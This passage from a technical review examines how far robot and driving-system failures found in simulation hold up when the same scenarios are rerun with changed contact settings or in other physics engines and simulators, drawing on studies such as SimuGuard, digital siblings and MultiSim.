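| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Stretching satin | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Flinging satin | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Stretching soft foam | 16.15 | 10.05 | 15.46 |
| Bending soft foam | 10.71 | 14.43 | 10.37 |

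No simulator was best across rigid objects, cloth and foam. Isaac Sim had the lowest error on the turntable and by far the highest for flung satin. Scores can be compared fairly within a row but not directly between experiments, because the same error gives a higher score where real trials are more repeatable. The differences within a row are large enough to matter when choosing a second engine.

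Newton's results with cubes are relevant to grasping. In one slope test with a wooden cube, the error was 24.68 in Newton, 0.02 in Isaac Sim and 0.07 in Genesis. Slow slipping in a softened contact could produce an error like this, although Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause. If slipping is responsible, a search in MuJoCo could report dropped mugs that a rerun in PhysX would correctly rule out.

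In other experiments, every simulator was wrong, so a rerun would not have helped. For the bouncing ball, even the most accurate simulator's error was more than 15 times the typical variation between real trials. In a real Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls, the last ball left with about 93% of the first ball's momentum. The simulators Isaac Sim and Newton transferred only a fifth to a quarter as much, and Genesis produced no valid run.

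The measured inputs may partly explain why several engines failed the Newton's cradle test. In their text prompts for video-generating models, Wang and colleagues state the balls' coefficient of restitution as 0.20. At that value, a ball passes on (1 + 0.20) / 2, or 60%, of its speed to a ball of equal mass at rest, which leaves 13% after four collisions. For 93% to remain after four collisions, the coefficient would have to be about 0.96. If the simulators received the same value as the video models, even a perfect engine would have failed this test. The failure of several engines therefore doesn't prove that they share a flaw in their physics.

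All three simulators modelled deformable objects poorly. For soft foam, even the best simulator's error was at least ten times the variation between real trials in stretching, shearing, twisting and bending. Genesis did better with a harder foam, with an error of 1.74 for stretching, but its error for bending was still about 10, and the other two were above 55. If a robot's policy has to handle sponges, bags or clothes, a failure in every engine is therefore weak evidence of a real one. A failure that appears in one engine but not another is also hard to interpret, because neither engine is accurate.

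### Tuning engines to real impacts

Some of these errors might come from using default settings. In an earlier study, Acosta and colleagues tuned Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet before comparing them. They searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that made each engine best reproduce 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. After tuning, the average position error was 13.5% of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo. The average rotation error was 16.5 degrees in Drake and Bullet and 21.7 degrees in MuJoCo. These averages include a few large errors, in which the simulated cube slid instead of bouncing and came to rest on the wrong face.

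Above a certain threshold, changing the stiffness hardly affected the error in any of the three engines, although MuJoCo and Bullet also needed enough damping. Acosta and colleagues also found that MuJoCo's stiffness setting made almost no difference in simulations of 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. This makes simulation easier in general, because engineers don't have to identify each parameter precisely. In a screen, however, ten reruns with different stiffness values may reveal little more than a single run.

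The cube's error was sensitive to friction in every engine, but the value that minimized it was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, while a tilt test on the real cube gave 0.18. The coefficient compensates for whatever else each engine gets wrong, so the same number doesn't produce the same behaviour in each. An engineer who copies a friction value from MuJoCo into Bullet may therefore make a real failure disappear. Varying friction in the second engine reduces this risk if the range is wide enough, which for this cube means from about half the measured value to twice it.

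Even after tuning, all three engines did badly on some of the tosses, often ones in which an edge or corner of the cube struck the table with friction, but the researchers couldn't find a property that reliably distinguished these tosses. Some of Cassie's landings also produced large errors at every setting. In these landings, the robot came down on the back of its feet and twisted, more in simulation than in reality. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the real feet touched the ground over an area, which can resist twisting, while both simulators applied forces at points.

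### Outcomes that no setting reproduces

The clearest evidence on the limits of tuning comes from Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*. They dropped a flat object between two lubricated sheets of glass, so that it could move in only two dimensions, and obtained 1,718 usable recordings. They compared these with six standard models of rigid impact. All six use the same equation for the velocity after an impact:

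velocity after = velocity before + M⁻¹ Jᵀ P

Here M and J mean the same as in an engine's equation of motion, and P is the impulse, the total push delivered during the impact. A surface can't pull, the bodies can't move further into each other, and the impact can't add energy. These limits still allow many values of P, and each model computes one from a friction coefficient and a restitution coefficient.

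Fazeli and colleagues fitted the two coefficients to each drop separately, which is the most favourable test of the models. But depending on the model, only 35.5% to 45.8% of the drops were within the range of outcomes it could produce. None of the models could produce back-spin, in which friction reverses the sliding direction of the contact point. Other misses were less serious. When the object landed with its contact point directly below its centre of mass, a model's possible outcomes shrank to a narrow band, so a little measurement noise alone could put the real outcome outside it.

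The fitted coefficients also lost their physical meaning. Across all drops, the best-fitting friction values were between 0.06 and 0.12, although a slope test had given 0.3, and using 0.3 made the predictions much worse. These were simplified models of single impacts rather than complete engines, but engines such as Bullet make the same rigid-body assumptions.

Ajay, Wu and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Augmenting Physical Simulators with Stochastic Neural Networks* that if some real outcomes match no choice of physics parameters, randomizing the parameters will not cover the range of real outcomes. They also used recordings of a real push that a robot had repeated 2,000 times at the same speed and contact point, in which the block didn't always end up in the same position.

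This limits a screen in two ways. A real failure that depends on back-spin won't appear in a simulator that can't produce back-spin, so the search won't find it and pass it to the screen. A candidate that fails at every friction value may still be false, because the real object could move in a way that none of those values produces.

### What changes when a policy is acting

In all these tests, the objects moved freely or followed a fixed motion. Even Cassie's simulated landings replayed motor torques recorded on the real robot, so no controller could react to an error. Because a policy reacts to new images, it may correct its grip after a simulated mug slides a centimetre too far, and the error then won't affect the result. But it may also respond badly to the mug's new position and drop it, so a small difference between engines can cause a failure.

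How much a simulator's error matters also depends on the task. After tuning, the average position error in Drake was about 1.4 centimetres, which is most of the margin for a mug standing two centimetres from the edge of a shelf but irrelevant for one in the middle of a table. A slow lift may also produce smaller errors than a toss.

In the drop test, 2% to 9% of the failures in one engine did not occur in another. This range can't serve as an estimate of how many candidates a screen would remove, because most of the objects that failed the test were unstable, while a search for policy failures picks out unusual contacts, where the engines' results probably differ more often.

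## Reruns of recorded episodes with contact settings changed

Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, which replays a simulated episode with the same movements but one contact setting changed. They applied it mainly to RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, simulated in PhysX. A policy controls the robot in these episodes, unlike in the drop and toss tests, so they show how often a contact error decides whether a task succeeds. The policy they studied most was LingBot-VA, which predicts future video along with its own movements.

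In one episode, LingBot-VA places a can inside a basket and lets go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot is not touching it. The can flies out and RoboTwin records a failure. The jump happens between two camera frames, so a video shows the can flying away but not what launched it.

### Replaying an episode exactly

A changed result can be attributed to the changed setting only if everything else in the replay is identical. SimuGuard records the motor commands and the state of every object at every physics step. To replay an episode, it rebuilds the scene from its seed and applies the recorded commands from the beginning. The policy doesn't run again, so its random choices can't affect the outcome.

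The replay has to start from the beginning because PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once objects touch. Motion restarted from a saved state drifts from the original by millimetres to centimetres. Some results also depend on values outside the physics, such as how far the policy commanded the gripper to open, which RoboTwin's success checks use. When Zhou and colleagues replayed 12 failures on a bowl-stacking task, only 7 had the same outcome without this value, and all 12 did with it. In a larger check, all 96 replayed failures matched their recordings bit for bit.

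### Flagging motion that nothing explains

SimuGuard flags objects that start moving at a contact faster than the robot or gravity can account for. The detector has three stages:

1. It flags an object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres within 240 milliseconds, and either fly free or keep hitting its container hard.
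2. It removes the flag if gravity explains the speed. An object that falls a height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), or 1.4 metres per second after 10 centimetres. The flag stays only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast as that.
3. It removes the flag if the robot moved the object indirectly, for example by pushing the basket around it. The flag stays only if the object moved at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever was carrying it.

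The gravity stage matters for tasks that involve dropping things. In a task of putting bottles in a bin, the first stage flagged 20 ordinary drops, and the gravity stage removed all of those flags.

Five robotics engineers then watched clips of the can task without knowing which ones SimuGuard had flagged. They judged the motion implausible in 37 of 40 flagged clips and in none of 20 others. The detector was much less reliable on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where only 26% and 30% of the flags that a researcher checked were real errors. A flag is therefore a good reason to examine a candidate failure more closely, but not enough to discard it.

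### A contact that did not exist

At the moment of ejection, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket wall, but the can had moved less than 1 millimetre in that step. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces reported as overlapping were a median of 15 millimetres apart.

The error comes from the routine that finds the closest points of two convex shapes, called GJK after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi. It works with small triangles, and it ignores any triangle so thin that it is practically a line. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, ignores a triangle with corners a, b and c when

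|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area, so a triangle can fail this test by being small as well as by being thin. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres isn't thin at all, but its value is (0.018 × 0.018)², or 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, just below the threshold of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The basket's wall consists of small pieces, so the routine can reject a perfectly good triangle there, stop early and return points that aren't the closest. PhysX then picks the wrong face of the wall and reports the gap plus the thickness of the wall as an overlap.

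The solver removes the whole overlap in one step. Moving 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second, close to the 4.4 that the can typically gains. Zhou and colleagues recomputed 20 false contacts and four real ones with PhysX 5.4.0, which has a far smaller threshold, 2⁻⁴⁶. The false contacts disappeared, and the real ones kept their depth.

This fix doesn't remove every false contact. In RoboDojo, which runs PhysX on a GPU, the engine reported a contact 13 millimetres deep between a test tube and its rack. When Zhou and colleagues continued the simulation from the same state on a CPU, the contact disappeared. The GPU version doesn't use the threshold, so this error must have another cause.

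### How many failures the error decided

LingBot-VA failed in 44 of 260 episodes on five tasks that involve thin-walled objects (baskets or stacked bowls). Of these failures, 40 contained an artifact, compared with 12 of 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. The share of artifacts among candidate failures can therefore vary widely within one benchmark, depending on which objects are in the scene.

An artifact doesn't necessarily affect the outcome of an episode. To test whether it did, Zhou and colleagues replayed each affected episode with a limit of 1 metre per second on the speed at which PhysX separates the ejected object from whatever it overlaps. The limit applied from 0.1 seconds before the first artifact until 0.2 seconds after it, and 21 of the 40 failures became successes. They also applied the same brief limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, ten of them failures, and no outcome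 changed. A screen could use this rerun to discard failures that become successes. Its selectivity here is promising, but nobody tried these scenes on a robot, so the ten failures without an artifact could include some that the simulator caused in another way.

The policy may not have caused all 19 remaining failures either. Many episodes contained several ejections, and the limit applied only to the first. The recorded movements also can't adapt if the can ends up somewhere new.

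Artifacts can also produce successes, because a can that is ejected sometimes lands back in the basket. Of 19 successes that contained an artifact, 10 became failures with the limit on. Some of these may be real weaknesses that the artifact hid, and a screen can't catch them because the search never reports them as failures. RoboTwin also skips any scene in which its own scripted demonstration fails, and it skipped 22 scenes on the can task. The demonstration had an artifact in 16 of them, and it succeeded in 13 of those with the limit on.

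Repairing the engine gave a clearer result than limiting it. Zhou and colleagues made the repair by changing the threshold, then ran new episodes with LingBot-VA on the five tasks. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference (719 successes in 780 episodes, compared with 721).

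Of the 83 scenes scored in both versions of the engine, eight failed only in the original, two failed only in the repaired version, and none failed in both. A screen that reran the original failures in the repaired engine would have discarded all eight. Some of those failures might have disappeared in any second attempt, though, since 15 of 37 scenes succeeded in some runs and failed in others across three earlier runs of the can task with nothing deliberately changed.

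The only hardware evidence comes from five policies, each of which the researchers tested 30 times on a real two-armed robot. The original engine ranked the HyVLA policy first, but it came fourth on the robot. The repaired engine's ranking matched the robot's except for one tie. This suggests that the repair brought the simulator closer to reality, but five policies is a very small sample and the comparison doesn't test individual failures. On RoboDojo, removing the episodes with artifacts didn't change the ranking of eight policies.

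### Which changes would have exposed the artifact

Zhou and colleagues also tested the ejection without a robot. They placed the can in 300 positions in the basket, nearly all of them overlapping it, and counted how often each engine ejected the can. Because these overlaps were real, the test measures how an engine separates objects, not whether it reports false contacts. The last column of the table shows how many failed episodes with an artifact in the recorded can task succeeded when the researchers reran them with the same change, applied from shortly before the first artifact until the end.

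| Engine and change | Positions in which the can flew out | Exit speed (m/s) | Failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, original settings | 91% | 8.77 | – |
| PhysX, can of 100 g instead of 10 g | 90% | 6.86 | 14 of 21 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 12 of 21 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 18 of 21 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 18 of 21 |
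| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 | – |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts | 42% | 1.99 | – |

In the 300 positions, making the can ten times heavier had almost no effect on how often PhysX threw it. Using more solver iterations, which should make the calculation more accurate, nearly doubled the can's launch speed. An engineer who varied only these two values would have concluded that the failure was robust. Limiting the separation speed exposed the problem only when the limit was low.

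A rerun in a second engine filters out this kind of ejection only at some settings. MuJoCo threw the can in 5% of positions when its time constant for removing an overlap was 20 milliseconds, the default, and in 42% when it was 8 milliseconds. Bullet pushed the can out of a 20-millimetre overlap at about 1 metre per second by default and at about 10 metres per second with stronger error correction. MuJoCo and Bullet have their own collision code, so they probably wouldn't report PhysX's false overlap. But MuJoCo can also report false contacts. In one episode of putting a mug in a microwave, it reported a 243-millimetre overlap between the mug and a plate of the microwave, although its own distance check gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug shot out of the gripper and the episode failed.

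A heavier can rarely prevented ejection in the 300 positions, but in the reruns of recorded episodes it turned 14 of the 21 failures into successes. When LingBot-VA ran afresh with the heavier can, its success rate rose from 74% to 96%. In the repaired engine, however, the policy succeeded in all 20 episodes with the original 10-gram can, so a failure that depends on a physical parameter can still be an artifact. Without the repaired-engine result, an engineer would naturally conclude that the policy has trouble with light cans.

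Pass or fail is also a crude measure of these reruns. In another experiment, the policy took control one second before the artifact and chose new movements, with the physics unchanged. This turned 10 of the 21 failures into successes, so the 12 successes with more solver iterations are little evidence that the iterations helped. The can's speed is more informative. Its median peak after the change was 1.4 metres per second with the 1-metre limit, 3.7 with the heavier can and 11.2 with more iterations, so only the limit stopped the ejection.

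### When the changed setting causes the failure

Keeping the same limit on for the whole episode can lower success rates. On a task of placing various objects in a basket, LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, and HyVLA's from 95% to 45%. Ejections don't explain the drop, because only one of LingBot-VA's 20 episodes still contained an artifact. A low limit leaves objects inside one another for longer, which may have weakened the robot's grip, but Zhou and colleagues didn't trace the cause. If an artifact caused a failure on this task, the rerun would have about an even chance of failing too, and the failure would then be tested on the robot. On the can task, however, the limit raised LingBot-VA's success from 67 to 81 of 90 episodes.

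Reruns can also lead researchers to discard failures for the wrong reason. When Zhou and colleagues applied the limit or the heavier can from the first step, both can-task failures without an artifact became successes. An early change slightly shifts every later contact, which can be enough to make a run succeed regardless of why it failed. Two failures are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are a reason to change solver settings only around the suspicious contact where possible.

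Some solver choices are wrong for a task. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot test set-ups. They found that one of PhysX's two solvers let objects and one robot's gripper sink into each other during grasping, so the team switched to the other solver. A screen that chose randomly between the two would have produced grasping failures unrelated to the candidates.

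### Choosing ranges for friction, mass and balance

A screen should vary friction, mass and centre of mass over plausible values, but the simulator's existing values are often a poor starting point. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a hammer that weighed 1 gram in simulation and should have weighed about 600. Varying its mass by 50% would not bring it near the real value. Correcting the masses on one RoboTwin task also reversed a comparison between a policy and a faster, approximate version of it. The original policy went from 21 percentage points behind to 5 points ahead.

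Engine defaults can be just as inaccurate. If the user doesn't enter a mass, PhysX gives the object the density of water throughout its collision shape, according to *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026). An empty 350-cubic-centimetre drinks can would weigh 350 grams instead of roughly 15.

A kitchen scale solves most of this problem for mass, and a tilt test gives a rough value for friction. Robots can also take these measurements. *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs* (2026) describes a robot that estimates an object's mass, and estimates its friction from forces recorded during sliding. The robot in *Poke and Strike* (2025) estimates friction and centre of mass with an uncertainty for each, and a screen could use those uncertainties directly as ranges. However,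 these estimates can inherit the simulator's errors. Some of the *Poke and Strike* robot's errors probably arose because the simulator treated a puck as touching the table at a single point.

Friction also depends on both surfaces in contact. In Verma and colleagues' simulation, PhysX averages the object's friction with the gripper's, which stays at the default of 0.5. Varying a mug's friction from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore varies the friction in the grasp only from 0.35 to 0.65. Engineers have to check the range at the contact itself, or the screen will cover a much narrower range than they intended.

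Li and colleagues used six policies to test how much it matters if these values are somewhat wrong. For a task of picking up an empty can, they combined masses of 10, 20, 40 and 80 grams with four gripper frictions from 0.25 to 2.0. They also varied the friction in a cabinet's drawer joints by a factor of 16. These changes moved the policies' success rates by up to 15% but barely affected how well the simulator ranked the policies. On the can task, the correlation between simulated and real success rates stayed between 0.957 and 0.990 in all 16 combinations.

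This is reassuring for comparing policies, but much less so for screening failures, which depends on the runs that change outcome. Each policy ran the can task at least 300 times in simulation, so a shift of even 10 percentage points means at least 30 runs changed outcome, and probably more, because some will have changed in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues also didn't vary the centre of mass.

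Verma and colleagues found a larger effect when they improved several things at once. They built two simulations of the same robot workstation, one with measured object sizes and estimated physical properties, and the other with sizes judged by eye and PhysX's defaults. They compared both with 200 real trials across five tasks and two policies. The simulated scores were off by an average of 7.0 percentage points in the first simulation and 17.5 in the second. But object shapes and the scene's appearance also differed, so friction and mass may account for only part of the improvement. Kaedim, which employs the researchers and developed the more careful method, also paid for the real trials.

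The centre of mass matters most when an object can turn. In *Phys2Real* (2025), a robot pushed a T-shaped block with a metal weight attached. One policy had trained in simulation with the weight at random positions, while another received the true centre of mass. With the weight at the top of the block, only the second policy did well, succeeding in 90% of trials. A simulator that puts the centre of mass in the middle of such a block models it incorrectly. The centre of mass may matter less for simple lifting. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) varied it across thousands of simulated pick-and-place runs and found no significant effect in a model of overall failure risk.

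### Failures that need a particular friction

Wide ranges of contact settings are more likely than narrow ones to include the true value, but they also make a screen discard real failures that occur only within a narrow range. One of the tasks in *SIMPACT* (2025) is to push an object without toppling it. The object can topple only at intermediate values of friction with the table, because it slides if friction is too low and doesn't move at all if friction is too high.

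Suppose a policy drops a real mug only when friction is between 0.35 and 0.45. If the screen draws friction evenly from 0.05 to 1.2, only 0.10 / 1.15, or 9%, of the reruns fall in that range. Ten reruns would produce fewer than one drop on average, so a rule that requires half of them to fail would discard the candidate failure. If the engineer has measured the friction as 0.4, give or take 0.1, and draws evenly from that range, half of the reruns should fail. If the measurement is 0.7, the candidate failure is irrelevant to this mug, although it might still matter for a more slippery one.

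Wide ranges can also keep failures that are artifacts of the simulator. Kim tested a scripted controller in 10,000 runs, varying friction from 0.05 to 1.2, mass from 50 grams to 2 kilograms, and six other properties. The controller failed in 67% of the runs. With that much variation, a candidate failure would recur in about two-thirds of reruns, whatever had originally caused it.

Most of the difficulty came from low friction. The controller's success rate was below 10% at a friction of 0.05 and above 70% beyond 0.8, and it crossed 50% at about 0.49. The crossing point also depended on mass. Kim's fitted equation for it is

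friction = (1.469 + 0.419 m) / (3.691 − 1.400 m)

where m is the mass in kilograms. This gives 0.43 for an object of 100 grams and 0.82 for one of a kilogram (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the equation). The same friction can therefore be easy for one object and hopeless for another, so a screen should vary friction and mass together and not one at a time.

An engineer can avoid both problems by recording the result at each friction value instead of averaging over the range. Of 20 reruns spaced evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, about three would fall inside a failing range 0.1 wide. Three drops in 20 look negligible as an average, but if they occur at neighbouring values, they suggest a failure that depends on friction, and a few more reruns around those values would confirm it. Kim used a similar method, first sampling the whole range and then concentrating on the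 region where success turned into failure.

Looking at each value separately also helps when the candidate failure is rerun in a second engine. The same friction value can produce different behaviour there, as it did with the tossed acrylic cube, so a narrow range around the measured friction could miss the failure. A wide sweep would still find it if the engineer looks for a cluster of failures rather than requiring most reruns to fail.

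## Replication studies: running the same failure in a second simulator

Rerunning a candidate failure in a second simulator changes the physics engine, the renderer and the sensor models together, whereas changing one contact setting tests only one suspected cause. The second simulator can therefore expose errors that nobody suspected, but if the result changes, the cause is harder to identify. Researchers have tried this mostly with driving software, where a test can be defined by as little as the shape of a road.

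### A pedestrian detector in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested PeVi, an industrial system that detects pedestrians and warns the driver but doesn't brake, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In the simulated scene, a car drives down a straight street and a pedestrian crosses from the right. Their scenario search varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting point. It favoured scenarios in which the car and pedestrian came close to colliding.

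Borg and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each simulator and kept ten scenarios from each run. All 400 scenarios from each simulator ended in a collision or a near miss, in which the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian or half a second of hitting them. The candidate failures are the 229 PreScan scenarios and 236 Pro-SiVIC scenarios in which PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian. The researchers then ran every scenario in the other simulator.

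| Search simulator | Rerun in | Candidate failures | Pedestrian missed again | Near miss, but pedestrian detected | No longer a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

The share of failures that replicate therefore depends heavily on which simulator the search ran in. If the other simulator were the real world, only a third of the failures found in PreScan would be real, compared with nearly all of those found in Pro-SiVIC.

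Much of the asymmetry comes from timing. The near miss disappeared in 125 of the 400 PreScan scenarios when they were rerun in Pro-SiVIC, and in 124 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios when they were rerun in PreScan. PeVi had originally missed the pedestrian in 106 of those 125 PreScan scenarios, but it had detected the pedestrian in 100 of the 124 Pro-SiVIC ones, so those 100 were never candidate failures. Detection accounts for the rest. Of the 123 PreScan failures that were still near misses in Pro-SiVIC, PeVi detected the pedestrian in 45 when they were rerun. It detected the pedestrian in none of the 212 Pro-SiVIC failures that were still near misses in PreScan.

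Borg and colleagues suggest that the simulators' models of movement and sensors could explain these differences, but they didn't test the explanations separately. Speed may have made the PreScan failures more fragile. In 181 of the 229, the car was travelling faster than 68 kilometres per hour. At that speed it covers almost 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a slight difference in timing would be enough to turn a near miss into a comfortable gap. Most of the Pro-SiVIC failures depended instead on which way the pedestrian was walking.

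Some failures were also bound to disappear in the second simulator. The search chose these scenarios because the car and the pedestrian came very close in the first one, so a change in timing was more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it.

A screen that keeps only repeated failures would discard all 106 PreScan failures that were no longer near misses when rerun. Those reruns provide little evidence about PeVi, because the pedestrian never came close enough to test it. Among the reruns that were still near misses, 63% of the PreScan failures persisted, almost twice the rate across all reruns. For the others, an engineer could move the pedestrian's starting point until the near miss returns, then check whether PeVi detects the pedestrian. A rerun can also fail to recreate the test conditions with the mug on the shelf. If the arm in the second simulator closes its gripper a centimetre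 lower, the mug may stay in the gripper because the robot never tried the weak grip near the rim.

Some measurements also changed less between simulators than others. When the PreScan scenarios ran in Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's smallest distance from the area that PeVi monitors changed by at least 1 metre in 12% of them. The shortest time to collision, which comes from a simulated sensor, changed by at least 3.5 seconds in 30%. Borg and colleagues therefore recommend search scores that depend as little as possible on a simulator's own sensor models.

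They also argue that if a driving system's performance doesn't carry over to another simulator, it would be too optimistic to expect it to carry over to a road. This is a good argument about successes, but a failure confined to one simulator isn't necessarily false, because that simulator may be the more accurate one for the scene. PeVi also missed the pedestrian in 38 Pro-SiVIC reruns of scenarios it had handled in PreScan. A screen would never find these failures, because it reruns only scenarios that failed in the first simulator.

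### Digital siblings

Borg and colleagues had no third source to settle disagreements. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) added one in *Two is Better Than One* to test whether agreement between two simulators predicts failures elsewhere. They call the two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, *digital siblings*. BeamNG models a car as a flexible network of masses and springs, while Udacity uses PhysX and treats the car as rigid.

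The software under test was a neural network that steers a car along its lane using camera images. Biagiola and colleagues used three designs, called Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. The method has four steps:

1. A separate search in each simulator generates roads that are difficult for the car.
2. Each simulator runs the roads found in the other, a step called migration, so that every road has a result in both.
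3. The roads are sorted into groups with the same number of turns and a similar sharpest bend.
4. For each group, the share of roads on which the car failed in one simulator is multiplied by the share in the other.

The result is a combined score for each group:

score = share failing in BeamNG × share failing in Udacity

If the car fails on half of a group's roads in each simulator, the group scores 0.25. If it never fails in one of the simulators, the group scores zero. Because the score is calculated for the whole group, it is still 0.25 when the car fails on one half of the roads in BeamNG and the other half in Udacity, even though no road fails in both. A screen for individual failures would have to compare the results road by road.

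Biagiola and colleagues then ran all the roads in a third simulator, including those that the siblings had ruled out. Most users of a screen can't do this, and it shows both what the siblings predicted correctly and what they missed. But the target was only a digital twin of the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car. In earlier research, three driving networks had produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles in this twin and on the physical car. That is encouraging, but similar steering overall doesn't guarantee failures on the same roads.

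The table compares each simulator's failure shares, and the siblings' combined score, with the failures in the twin. Correlation measures how closely the two rise and fall together across groups. The area under the precision-recall curve is more relevant to screening. Precision is the share of flagged groups that contain a failure in the twin, which resembles a reproduction rate. Recall is the share of failing groups that the method flags, so low recall means the screen would wrongly discard many failures. The area averages precision across all levels of recall. Perfect prediction gives 1, and random guessing would give roughly 0.1 to 0.2 here.

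| Network and images | Correlation: BeamNG | Correlation: Udacity | Correlation: both | Area: BeamNG | Area: Udacity | Area: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
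| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

The rows marked "photo-like" use simulated images that another network altered to resemble those from the real car's camera. Eight of the nine correlations are lower in these rows, and the exception is Udacity's correlation for Epoch.

The pair had the highest correlation in four of the six rows and the largest area in four. BeamNG alone was better on both measures for Chauffeur with simulated images and had a slightly larger area for Dave-2 with photo-like images. For Epoch with photo-like images, the pair had the largest area, but its correlation was lower than either simulator's.

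The area averaged over the six rows is 0.58 for BeamNG, 0.50 for Udacity and 0.60 for the pair, so adding Udacity to BeamNG improved prediction very little. The pair is useful mainly because an engineer usually doesn't know beforehand which simulator predicts better. Here BeamNG was the better predictor in most rows, even though Udacity, which shares the Unity game engine with the twin, would have been the obvious choice.

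A more detailed measurement helped more than a second simulator did. Biagiola and colleagues repeated the comparison using the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane instead of pass or fail. For Chauffeur with simulated images, the area for BeamNG alone rose from 0.774 to 0.940. Across the six rows, BeamNG alone averaged 0.63, more than the pair of simulators did with pass or fail. Using the distance measure for the pair raised the average slightly further. A near failure in one simulator can be an outright failure in another, and a pass-or-fail result hides this. An engineer screening the dropped mug could record how far it slips between the fingers as well as whether it falls.

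### Searching in two simulators at once

Digital siblings combine the results only after both searches have finished, so each search can spend much of its time on failures that occur in one simulator. Sorokin and colleagues built a tool called MultiSim that runs every road in two simulators during the search itself. Each road x receives four scores:

F(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), d(x), a(x))

Here f₁ and f₂ measure how far the car strays from the centre of its lane in each simulator, and d is the difference between them. The search minimizes d to favour roads on which the simulators agree. The last score, a, measures how different the road is from earlier ones, to keep the search from returning the same failure repeatedly. A road counts as better than another if it is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one.

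Sorokin and colleagues tested three lane-keeping systems on pairs of simulators drawn from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car. They then reran each failure five times in a simulator that had not been used in the search. They called a failure *valid* if it recurred in all five reruns, which confirms it in simulation but not on a road. On average, 70% of the failures found by MultiSim were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

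The comparison with single-simulator search favors MultiSim. A single-simulator failure had to recur in all ten reruns, five in each of the two other simulators, while a MultiSim failure had to recur in only five, because one of the other simulators had already taken part in the search. Suppose each simulator independently confirms 69% of single-simulator failures. Both would then confirm 0.69 × 0.69, or 48%, which is almost exactly the reported figure. On that assumption, the joint search would have improved the confirmation rate in any one simulator by only about a percentage point. If the two simulators tend to confirm the same failures, the improvement is larger, up to 23 points. Failures from the digital siblings had to pass the same five reruns as MultiSim's, so the 5-point gap between them is easier to interpret.

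The share of valid failures also varied widely between simulator pairs. For Dave-2, 99% of the failures from BeamNG and Donkey were valid, but only 55% of those from BeamNG and Udacity. For TCP, which also receives a planned route, the figures were about 25% for BeamNG and Donkey and 80% for BeamNG and Udacity. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the best pair depends on whether a system's weaknesses are in control or perception. But changing the pair also changed the simulator that checked the results, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

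Sorokin and colleagues used Udacity to check the failures from BeamNG and Donkey, and noticed that its car could steer less sharply than the others. They think this caused many failures specific to Udacity, and may explain why it seemed reliable as a final check. A car that can't turn tightly enough will fail on many difficult roads, whatever the driving software does. The 99% may therefore partly reflect how easily the car fails in Udacity. All three systems did complete 16 simpler roads in every simulator, so the car doesn't always fail there. A better control would be to test the car in Udacity on difficult roads where it had succeeded in both other simulators.

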